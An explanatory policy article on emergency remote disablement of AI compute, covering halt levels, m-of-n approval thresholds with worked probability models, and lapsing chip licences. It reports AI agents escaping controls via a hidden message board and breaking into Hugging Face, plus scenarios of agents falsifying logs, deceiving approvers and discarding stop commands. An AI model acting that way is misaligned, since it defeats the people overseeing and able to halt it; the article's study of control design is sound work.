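# Speed and Checks in the Emergency Remote Disablement of AI Compute

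## What remote disablement of AI compute means, and the two ways it can go wrong

Remote disablement of AI compute means stopping or slowing the computing hardware behind an AI system from a distance, without the cooperation of the person at the machine. Compute is processing power, which in practice comes from thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that developers use to train a model and later run it for users. Policy researchers focused on controlling compute because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that distinguish compute from data, algorithms and finished models. Outsiders can detect training runs because they need buildings that draw a great deal of power, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and the number of operations in a run is a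 measurable but rough proxy for what the resulting model can do.

Politicians and newspapers mostly call the remote disablement of AI compute an "AI kill switch". The idea comes from heavy industry, where automatic safety systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. For AI, a halt means any emergency stop of a chip, data centre, model service or network. It is useful only if it happens in time. But whoever can order a halt also has power over everyone whose work depends on the hardware, including rival companies and other countries. Requiring several independent people to agree first guards against abuse of that power but delays the halt.

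### The levels at which a halt can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible halts by "intervention level", the layer of the technology at which the stop takes effect. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch, who may not have built the AI or own it. Actions at each level also vary in breadth. For example, an owner of physical infrastructure can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and broader actions stop more unrelated work.

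The deepest level is the chip. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested building a keep-alive signal into every data-centre chip, so that the chip stops working unless a message from the authorities arrives each minute. Whoever sends that message controls the switch, rather than the company that bought the chip. The same check could be built into the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and governs its basic functions. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already verifies a signature on its firmware at start-up, so the manufacturer is the natural party to control a switch at this level. Either way, stopping the chip ends every job on it, including harmless ones. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) rejects the full-chip kill switch as too drastic for that reason,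 and because some threats do not need a complete stop. It proposes slowing the chip by degrees instead.

Remote disablement of chips is so far only a proposal. Ansari lists it among the mechanisms that still need research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the most detailed design, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, but warns that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace what is already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in data centres would meanwhile keep running outside any such scheme. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act in the US Congress avoids language that suggests mandatory kill switches.

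One level up, the operator of a data centre can cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes unplugging particular chips or servers from unplugging the whole site, which also stops any important non-AI computing in the same building. It advises separating AI and non-AI computing in advance. An electricity utility can also cut the site off from outside, but this does not reliably shut it down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

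A network halt isolates the chips but leaves them running. Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the landlords of shared data centres can impose one. They can block a single address, which affects almost nobody else, or cut the connections of many users. According to Colgan and colleagues, the difficulty is that a complete cut-off requires reaching many private owners, and one missed path may defeat it.

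The top layer is the model service, the software through which customers use a model that runs on somebody else's machines. The developer or the cloud provider can disable it. Cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts, but a suspended customer can move to a provider in another country, and suspension does not affect hardware on the customer's own premises. The action can be very narrow. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) or a company's entire account. A developer that withdraws a whole model, by contrast, cuts off every user and every product built on it, but this does not affect copies on machines the developer does not control.

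Model services have been shut down before. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the order shut down both models worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts.

### Failed halts and wrongful halts

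A failed halt is a justified halt that comes too late or not at all. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made that estimate in hindsight. If it is right, there was ample time for a halt, but nobody knew one was needed.

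A wrongful halt is one that somebody orders by mistake, on false evidence or as an abuse of power. Suppose a government controls the signal that keeps a neighbour's AI chips running, and lets it lapse during a trade dispute. Nobody was using the chips for anything dangerous, but the neighbour's hospitals and firms lose their computing until their government concedes. No government has done this, because nobody has built the mechanism for it.

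The case for speed rests on two threats. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own and its operators can no longer restrain it. Colgan and colleagues give a detailed hypothetical. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs. The developer of the original model has no control over the adapted version, so it cannot shut the agent down through the model service.

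The other threat is misuse, where a person directs a system to do harm. There is usually someone who can be ordered to stop, and the remedies can be narrow. Feldgoise and colleagues mention blocking the offender's internet address or access to the model. For an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge, they expect a combination of broader switches and more coordination between the people who control them. This makes a halt harder to design, because loss of control probably leaves less room for delay than most misuse does, yet it requires more owners to act and cuts off service to more bystanders.

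Other threats call for checks, and the first is coercion of rivals. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because a single holder of the switch would have power over other states that many of them would not accept. Before the current wave of bills, Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objected that the US government could unilaterally shut down users' computing. Supporters of governance through hardware concede much of this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which describes how states might use chips with such guarantees, warns that the governments in control could use them to serve their own interests.

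Governments could also abuse remote disablement within their own countries. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* raised the prospect of regimes shutting down projects they dislike, and noted that a switch in every chip would be an attractive target for hackers. An attacker who had stolen the right key could do damage with little effort, because a forged order would make the victim's own hardware disable itself. Compute could also be disabled by mistake. Nitzberg told Hall that people would have to decide when to use the switch, possibly before they have all the information.

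### Four times: detecting, deciding, carrying out, verifying

Describing a halt as "fast" or "slow" conflates four different times. The time to detect runs from the start of the dangerous activity until someone who can respond learns of it. The time to decide runs from then until a valid order exists. The time to carry out the order is how long the switch takes to work, and the time to verify is how long it takes to confirm that the system has stopped and is not running somewhere else.

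OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets time limits for detecting a problem and for deciding whether to act. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the order to pause would come an hour after the first sign in the monitoring.

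The detection figure is less trustworthy than the decision figure because it counts time only from when the monitoring flags something. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times.

OpenAI decides quickly partly because the people who receive the alarm work for the company that owns the switch. Decisions between organisations take longer. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such switches, supposes that a developer who spots a danger in another company's system could need hours, days or longer to reach and persuade the right people. Colgan and colleagues say that a halt can fail because people take too long to agree that control is lost, and that a capable system could cause this delay by deceiving or persuading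 those who would otherwise order the shutdown. Each additional approver therefore adds a safeguard against error but is also another person the system might mislead.

In simple cases, a shutdown can be verified from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring a data centre's power draw, with allowance for its backup generators, or using cameras if only some of the servers are off. Verification is harder when an agent can copy itself to other machines, because shutting down one data centre doesn't show that the copies have stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues want four things settled before the order goes out: how to verify the shutdown, where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls the means of taking that action.

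Extra approvals lengthen only the time to decide, so how much they matter depends on how long detection and shutdown take. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' activity went unnoticed for months, and a rule letting any single employee order a shutdown would have saved no time during that period. When an alarm comes within minutes and the switch works in seconds, a committee that needs a day to convene accounts for nearly all of the delay.

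### Approvals, and ways to act before they are in

An approver is a person or body whose consent counts towards a halt or a restart. An approval threshold, written m-of-n, requires at least m of n approvers to agree before an action takes effect. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, for example, three of the five must agree. Engineers can build this rule into the system with a threshold signature, a cryptographic signature that requires at least m of n key holders to produce it. If m is at least two, a thief who steals one key cannot forge an order.

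How many parties must agree to disable a chip depends on whether signatures are required to run it or to stop it. A lapsing licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to run, and it expires after a set time or amount of use unless someone renews it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an arrangement in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. Running the chip then takes one signature, and disabling it takes a refusal by every state on the list. In general, if a chip needs m of n signatures to keep running, n − m + 1 refusals will stop it. With five signatories and a threshold of three, three refusals are enough. Requiring all five to sign is the strictest check on running the chip but the weakest check on disabling it, because any one of them can stop it by refusing.

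Ansari finds that proposals to share the power to disable AI compute among several jurisdictions are only concepts, without a detailed design. A related idea, a "two-person rule" for starting large training runs, has no prototype either, and one open question is what should happen when a signatory does not answer.

Delegated emergency authority is one answer to that question. It gives one person or a small group the power, in advance, to act before the usual approvals arrive. OpenAI's response teams have something like this authority within their own company, and doubt leads to a pause. Under an ordinary approval threshold for halts, the system keeps running if approvers are unsure or don't respond.

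Under confirmation, an emergency halt continues only if a larger or higher body later approves it. Automatic expiry ends the halt, or the power to order one, at a set time unless somebody renews it. This limits how long a wrongful halt can last, but it may also let a dangerous system restart if the people who should renew the halt fail to do so.

After-the-fact review is an examination of the halt, after it has been ordered, by a person or body other than the one that ordered it. It comes too late to prevent the first hours of a wrongful halt, but it can end the halt sooner and hold whoever ordered it accountable, if the reviewer has the power to do these things.

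## What extra approvals cost in time and buy in protection

A simple model can show how much delay each extra signature adds and how much protection against abuse it provides. The model's inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast a panel of approvers would respond to an AI emergency, or how often its members would sign an order they should refuse.

Reliability engineers face a similar trade-off in automatic safety systems. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that such a system can fail to act on a real demand or act without one. Engineers guard against both failures with "MooN" voting rules, under which the system acts when at least M out of N redundant components call for it. In *Modeling safety instrumented systems with MooN voting architectures*, Torres-Echeverría, Martorell and Thompson (2011) modelled how often these arrangements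 fail on demand and how often they trip for no reason. Sensors vote almost at once, but people take time to reach and convince, and they can be bribed or threatened.

A threshold signature lets a machine check that enough parties have approved an order. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US standards institute, invites schemes in which several parties hold shares of one secret key and together produce a signature that is interchangeable with an ordinary one. A chip that can already check ordinary signatures could therefore check one that requires three of five parties, without new circuitry. The parties never reassemble the key, according to *Threshold Cryptography* (ICMC, 2026), the notice for a conference talk. A scheme that prevents forgery may still be easy to obstruct. Brandão and Peralta note that some security proofs deliberately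 allow an attacker to abort the signing, which would prevent a halt order from taking effect. NIST is still gathering candidate schemes and scheduled a third round of preview talks for September and October 2026.

Cryptography does not determine who should hold the shares. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats that choice as a basic assumption about trust.

### Five approvers and a 24-minute deadline

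Suppose five approvers receive a request at the same moment. Their response times are independent and exponential, with a mean of 20 minutes. "Exponential" means that someone who has not yet answered is as likely to answer in the next minute as at the start, so most replies come fairly soon and a few come very late. With five people still to answer, the first reply takes 20/5 = 4 minutes on average. Four people remain, so the next takes another 20/4 = 5 minutes. The expected wait for m signatures is

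20 × (1/5 + 1/4 + … + 1/(5 − m + 1)) minutes.

Now suppose a halt is useful only within 24 minutes. By then each approver has signed a justified order with probability 1 − e^(−24/20), or about 0.7. Each would sign an abusive order with probability 0.05. If they act independently, the chance that at least m of them sign is

P(m) = Σ C(5, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k), summed from k = m to k = 5,

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of five, and p is 0.7 for a justified order and 0.05 for an abusive one.

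| Signatures required | Expected wait | Justified halt within 24 minutes | Abusive halt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 min | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 9 min | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 16 min | 83.7% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 26 min | 52.8% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 46 min | 16.8% | almost nil |

The second signature offers the best trade-off. It adds five minutes and lowers reliability by about three percentage points, but it cuts the risk of abuse by nine-tenths. The third cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 20, but with it one justified halt in six misses the deadline. Requiring everyone to sign means waiting for the slowest person, whose signature alone takes 20 minutes on average.

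The 0.7 is optimistic, because it assumes that every approver eventually signs a justified order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. Anyone there could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Perez also classified reports of AI incidents with the help of two language models. In 340 of the 972 incidents that nobody stopped (35%), a means of stopping the system was available but went unused. Most incidents in the database involved harms such as deepfakes and biased classification, so the figure is weak evidence about a panel whose job is to order halts, but it is still a reason to allow for approvers who hesitate.

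If each approver has a one-in-five chance of never being convinced, the probability that a given approver signs within 24 minutes falls from 0.7 to 0.56. A rule requiring three of five signatures then succeeds in time in 61% of cases instead of 84%. The success rate for a rule requiring one of five drops only slightly, to 98%.

### Choosing the threshold

The best approval threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often abusive and justified requests occur. Let c be the chance of an abusive request times the harm from granting it, divided by the chance of a justified request times the harm from failing to grant it. Raising the threshold from two signatures to three changes the outcome only when exactly two approvers sign, which happens with 13.2% of justified requests and 2.1% of abusive ones. The third signature is therefore worth requiring if c is greater than the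 ratio of those two rates, about 6.2.

Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved the general problem for identical, independent components and noted that it also applies to committees. If q₁ is the chance that a component fails to act when it should, and q₂ the chance that it acts when it should not, the best threshold is the smallest whole number at or above

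(ln c − n ln r) ÷ ln(t/r), where t = (1 − q₁)/q₂ and r = q₁/(1 − q₂).

With q₁ = 0.3, q₂ = 0.05 and n = 5, one signature is best when c is below 0.14, two when it is between 0.14 and 6.2, three up to 274, and four up to about 12,100. These ranges are wide enough that a designer who knows the costs only to within a factor of ten could still often pick the right threshold.

The formula assumes that approvers are more likely to sign a justified order than an abusive one. If the reverse is true, Sah shows that the best rule is either to act always or to require unanimity. A system that deceives its overseers, as in the scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, would push approvers towards signing the wrong orders. Approvers may also differ in skill. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, which covers both relay circuits and juries, derives the conditions under which a simple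 vote count is the best rule, and a panel with one much better-informed member may not meet them.

Adding approvers can improve both speed and protection. Under the same assumptions, requiring three signatures from a panel of nine takes under 8 minutes on average, meets the deadline 99.6% of the time and lets through 0.8% of abusive orders, which is better than two-of-five on all three measures. By this calculation, a larger panel would resolve the trade-off, but only if the new members are independent of the old ones.

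### Approvers who fail together

Suppose there is a 1% chance that one actor controls all five approvers, such as a government that can compel them or a hacker who has broken into their shared signing software. The risk that an abusive order succeeds is then at least 1% at any threshold. It becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × P(m), which is 3.2% for two signatures, 1.1% for three and 1.0% for four or five. Moving from three signatures to four now lowers the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, but still cuts the share of justified halts that arrive in time from 84% to 53%.

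Control over only some of the approvers also weakens the protection. If two of the five answer to the same government and it orders them to sign, a three-of-five rule requires only one more signature from the other three. The chance of getting it is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, compared with a 0.12% chance of getting three signatures from five independent approvers.

Shared outages limit speed in the same way. If a network failure cuts off all five approvers in 2% of emergencies, even a one-signature rule cannot succeed more than 98% of the time.

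Engineers call these common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, set out the standard way to estimate them, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to causes that disable every component at once. For components with failure rate λ that engineers test at intervals of τ, the average chance of failing on demand is roughly

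[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2 for one-out-of-two voting, and

[(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2 for two-out-of-three.

The second term is the same in both. With λτ = 0.02 and β = 10%, for example, shared causes contribute 0.1% under either rule, while independent failures contribute about 0.01% under one-out-of-two and 0.03% under two-out-of-three. A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a shutdown. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the checklist's scores look arbitrary. No comparable estimate exists for people who hold keys to AI hardware, so the 1% above could be far too low.

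Their remedies are to separate the components and make them different. For approvers, that would mean having different employers, legal jurisdictions, signing software and, where possible, sources of evidence.

Evidence may be the hardest of these to separate. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. If all five approvers read the same logs and the AI system has falsified them, asking a sixth person to read them adds little protection. In a small example of shared error from Perez's study, Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the two language models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or high-stakes, and reclassified five.

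For the same reason, extra signatures protect less against honest mistakes than against abuse. A false alarm may look real to every approver. If each approver would approve a false alarm with probability 0.4 instead of 0.05, a three-of-five rule lets through 32% of false alarms, even when the approvers judge independently.

### One approver to start, three to continue

A two-stage rule is meant to combine the speed of one signature with the protection of three. Any one of five approvers can halt the hardware for 24 hours, and the halt continues after that only if three of the five confirm it.

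*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes something close to this for a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Any staff member who fears an imminent and extreme risk could trigger an initial halt, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A single designated contact would carry out the instruction. If that person took as long to respond as the approvers in the model, this step would add 20 minutes.

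In the model, the two-stage rule starts a justified halt after 4 minutes on average instead of 16, and within 24 minutes in 99.8% of cases instead of 83.7%. If the approvers agree that the danger is real, they will almost certainly confirm the halt in time, because they have 24 hours and each takes 20 minutes on average to respond. If each approver has a one-in-five chance of never being convinced, about 6% of justified halts would end after a day for lack of a third signature, and the dangerous system could restart.

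*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would require technical teams to make a safety case to a board before training resumes, and suggests a supermajority vote for the decision. But if a restart needs four votes out of five, two approvers can keep a wrongful halt in place indefinitely by voting no.

Under the two-stage rule, an abusive halt has the same 0.12% chance of lasting beyond the first day as under the three-of-five rule. But it has a 22.6% chance of starting, and it may then last the full 24 hours.

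The approver who ordered the halt can order another when the 24 hours run out, so one person can keep the hardware off indefinitely without winning a vote. Barring that person from ordering again helps only partly, because an accomplice on the panel can order the next halt.

The remedy is to attach the limit to the hardware. Once a halt lapses without confirmation, any new halt of the same machines within a set period, say 30 days, needs three signatures from the start. The limit has to apply whatever reason the approver gives, because anyone acting in bad faith can think of a new one. It also has to cover orders that name a slightly different set of machines. However, someone who wants to protect a dangerous system could order a pointless halt and let it lapse, which would remove the one-person stop for a month. During that month, three of the panel's five members could still order a halt,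 with an average wait of 16 minutes.

### Comparing the expected harms

Let D be the harm from each hour of delay to a justified halt and W the harm from each hour of a wrongful one. Let J and A be the numbers of justified and abusive requests in a year. Compared with a plain three-of-five rule, the two-stage rule saves 11.7 minutes, or 0.194 hours, on each justified halt. On each abusive request it adds a 22.5% chance of a 24-hour wrongful halt, which is 5.4 hours on average. It is therefore the better rule when

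0.194 × J × D > 5.4 × A × W, or J × D > 28 × A × W.

If justified and abusive requests are equally common, the two-stage rule does less expected harm than requiring three signatures from the start only if an hour of delay does at least 28 times as much harm as an hour of wrongful halt. If justified requests are ten times as common, a ratio of 2.8 is enough. A one-signature rule with no expiry starts a halt just as fast as the two-stage rule, but its wrongful halts can last far longer than a day. It does better only where the panel would fail to confirm a justified halt.

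Requiring two signatures to start a halt often works better than either alternative. Suppose any two approvers can order the 24-hour halt and three must confirm it. With equally common requests, this arrangement causes the least expected harm when D is between about 5 and 59 times W. One person should be able to act alone only when D is more than about 59 times W.

The disadvantage of the two-stage rule comes mostly from the length of the first halt. If it lasted one hour, the required ratio of D to W would fall from 28 to about 1.2, and the model's approvers would still produce three signatures in time in 99.9% of justified cases. Real approvers sleep, travel and need to examine evidence, so a one-hour limit would require a panel that is always on duty. Alternatively, the first halt could stay at 24 hours, but any three approvers could lift it early. If a single approver abused the power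 to halt, the third vote to lift would arrive after about 22 minutes, and the required ratio would drop below one half if the machines restart quickly. However, an AI system could then restart itself by deceiving three approvers.

Assuming a constant harm per hour probably understates the value of speed against a system that spreads. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic scenario in which a rogue system has reached only a few data centres that the authorities can easily find and shut off. Each further site the system reaches makes that scenario less likely. If the harm doubled every 20 minutes, it would on average have grown 1.2-fold by the time of a one-signature halt, 1.8-fold with three signatures and ninefold with five. Most of this growth comes from rare, very slow replies, which the average waiting times in the table do not show.

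A single wrongful halt can also be intolerable even when the average harm is acceptable. Perez points out that stopping an escalator without cause can injure the riders. If a data centre runs hospital records or emergency dispatch, people could die well before the 24 hours are up, and no later vote can undo that. A day may also be enough for an abuser, since even a brief shutdown during an election or a military crisis could force a concession. In such cases a 22.6% chance of a one-day halt is too high whatever the ratio of D to W. One approver acting alone should then be able only to slow the chips or isolate the suspect machines, and a full halt should need three signatures from the start.

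## Chip licences that lapse unless renewed

The five approvers in the calculation had to send an order that reached the hardware. With a lapsing licence, no order has to reach the hardware, because anyone with the power to stop the chip can withhold its next signed permission and wait for the current one to expire. The length of the licence determines how long that wait is and how soon honest users lose their computing when renewal fails for an innocent reason.

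### How an embedded off-switch works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered across an AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without. One might perform additions, for example, while another routes packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. The blocks work independently, and each follows the same cycle:

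1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its operation is unavailable.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip sends the nonce to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a private key. The result is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
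5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops until a new licence arrives.

An old licence is useless because it matches a nonce that the block has already discarded. The nonces are 128 bits long, so a repeat is extremely unlikely even after trillions of licences. The public key can check signatures but not produce them, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal.

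When the blocks run out of allowance, the chip may still have power, but it can no longer add or route data correctly, so its results are useless. To use it without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. A focused ion beam can edit individual circuits, but most of these tools are too coarse for the smallest features on modern AI chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits on every chip.

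The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against electrical snooping and deliberate glitches takes a lot of extra circuitry. But even if every block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would occupy only 2.5% of the chip. Ansari's concern is a reason to expect higher costs or fewer blocks, but it does not rule out the design.

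No prototype exists. Chip designers would have to fit the blocks into their layouts, and a faulty block could stop a paying customer's work. Each renewal also sends about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the chip, which may worry operators who keep their data centres offline to prevent leaks. *Embedded Off-Switches* leaves open who should decide on renewals and treats approval by several parties as future work.

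### Firmware licences and flexHEG

A licence check in firmware could arrive sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed a firmware update that makes existing chips check each licence for a valid signature, the chip's own identity number and a licence number higher than any already used. Petrie estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. However, an attacker with physical access would have to defeat only one mechanism per chip, compared with thousands in Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch. Doing this reliably on thousands of chips might still be hard.

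Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would control how a chip is used as well as whether it runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" that would monitor the work passing through an AI chip and enforce rules about it, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A secure enclosure would surround the hardware and could disable the chip permanently if someone tried to break in. The rules could change after the chip was sold, but only if enough parties from a list fixed in advance approved the update.

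Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG built directly into new chips would displace older hardware at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to finished chips would be faster but easier to undo. Ansari says that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip.

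### Stopping a chip without sending it a message

An active stop command is a message that tells a running chip to halt, and it works only if it reaches the chip. The chip's holder can block it by unplugging a cable, and an AI system that controls the host computer could discard it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* accepts that both people and AI models may try to block an external trigger.

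An operator cannot evade a lapsing licence by disconnecting the chip, because that also cuts off renewals. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes this design because smuggled chips may be in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet, where no "off" signal would reach them.

A chip's holder could try to delay a shutdown by storing licences in advance. Petrie's firmware design lets a chip hold several licences so that routine renewals do not interrupt its work, but a user with three spare one-day licences could keep running for three days after renewals end. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a user has used up the old licences before issuing more. In the embedded design, each licence works with only one nonce (a number used once), but the authoriser still has to limit how many licences it signs, because each valid signature adds to the chip's allowance.

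A licence also lasts longer if the chip is used less. An embedded off-switch counts operations, so a "one-day licence" permits the number of operations the chip performs in a day at full speed, and lasts two days at half that rate. The firmware design counts ticks of the chip's clock, which track time more closely. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ ticks, or about eight days on Nvidia's older A100 chip, which runs at 1.41 gigahertz.

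In both designs, a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. If a site's operator cuts the power even briefly, the chips need new licences before they can work again, so the authoriser can prevent a restart. But after an ordinary power cut, honest users also need the licensing service to restart their chips, however long their licences were.

### The licence length sets the speed

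Suppose a chip runs at full speed, holds one licence of length L and renews it only when it runs out. If the authoriser decides at a random moment to stop the chip, the time left on the licence is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. The chip therefore stops after L/2 on average, and after L at most.

An outage of the licensing service stops an honest user's chip if it lasts longer than the time left on the licence. For an outage of length T, the chance of this is T/L when T is shorter than L, and certain otherwise. The average computing time lost per chip is

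T²/(2L) if T is at most L, and T − L/2 if T is longer.

The table shows this for a six-hour outage. It also shows how often the chip would stop within the 24-minute deadline calculated earlier, even if the decision to stop it took no time.

| Licence length | Longest wait | Average wait | Stops within 24 minutes | Honest chips stopped by a 6-hour outage | Average time lost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
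| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.06% | 0.8% | 1.5 minutes |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 12 hours | 1.7% | 25% | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 40% | 100% | 5.5 hours |

A 30-day licence helps against smuggling, because a stolen chip stops working within weeks, but it is almost useless in an emergency. Even the one-hour licence usually expires after the deadline. The one-minute signal that Nitzberg suggested would meet the deadline easily, with an average wait of 30 seconds, but any interruption to the signal longer than a minute would stop every chip that depended on it.

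*Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps days, for engineers to restore a broken connection, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. This would protect honest users well, but an emergency halt would take a day or more on average.

Users can reduce their risk from outages by renewing early, but this slows a deliberate halt. If everyone renews when half the licence is left, no outage shorter than L/2 stops anyone, but the authoriser must wait at least L/2 after refusing a renewal for the chips to stop. If the decision to stop comes at a random moment between renewals, the average wait from decision to halt rises from L/2 to 3L/4.

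For outages shorter than the licence, halving L halves the average wait and doubles the average loss. The best length therefore depends on how the two harms compare. Let J again be the number of justified halts in a year, with D and W the hourly harm from delay and from a wrongful halt. If there are K outages a year, each of length T, the expected yearly harm is

J × D × L/2 + K × W × T²/(2L),

which is smallest when

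L = T × √(K × W ÷ (J × D)).

With one six-hour outage a year, one justified halt a century and D equal to 25 times W, the best licence length is 12 hours. *Embedded Off-Switches* happens to assume the same interval when it estimates how many nonces the blocks will use. The formula holds only while K × W is at least J × D. Once delay becomes the greater harm, in this example when D exceeds 100 times W, the licence should be as short as the licensing service can manage.

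The hardware may not allow very short licences. In the firmware design, a chip can record used licences by permanently setting spare bits in its memory, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these bits. A chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life would need licences that each last about 18 days. The chip could instead send a fresh random number to be signed at each renewal, which avoids the limit but complicates the system.

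Embedded blocks create a different burden because each one needs its own signature. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would require a billion signatures per renewal, or about 390 a second for 30-day licences, 11,600 for one-day licences and 278,000 for one-hour licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists two open research questions about licences: what size they should be and how to verify them across hundreds of thousands of chips.

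The time to stop one chip can also differ from the time to stop an AI system. If 10,000 chips have 30-day licences that expire at evenly spaced times, one chip stops every 4.3 minutes after renewals end. A training run that needs all of them would soon be disrupted unless the operator had spares. Copies of a finished model that each run on a few chips would stop gradually, with half still running after 15 days.

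### Refusing a renewal

When m of n parties must sign each renewal, n − m + 1 refusals stop the chip. Requiring more signatures therefore lowers the number of refusals needed, from three under a 3-of-5 rule to one under a 5-of-5 rule.

The binomial model's speed and abuse figures therefore apply to the number of refusals. The next table uses the same assumptions and adds an independent 2% chance that each signatory is offline when a renewal is due.

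| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chip | Average time to gather them | Abusive halt succeeds | Renewal fails because signatories are offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 4 min | 22.6% | 9.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 9 min | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 16 min | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 46 min | almost nil | almost nil |

The chip then runs until its current licence ends. With one-hour licences and a 3-of-5 rule, it takes on average 16 minutes to gather the refusals and another 30 minutes for the licence to lapse, a total of 46 minutes.

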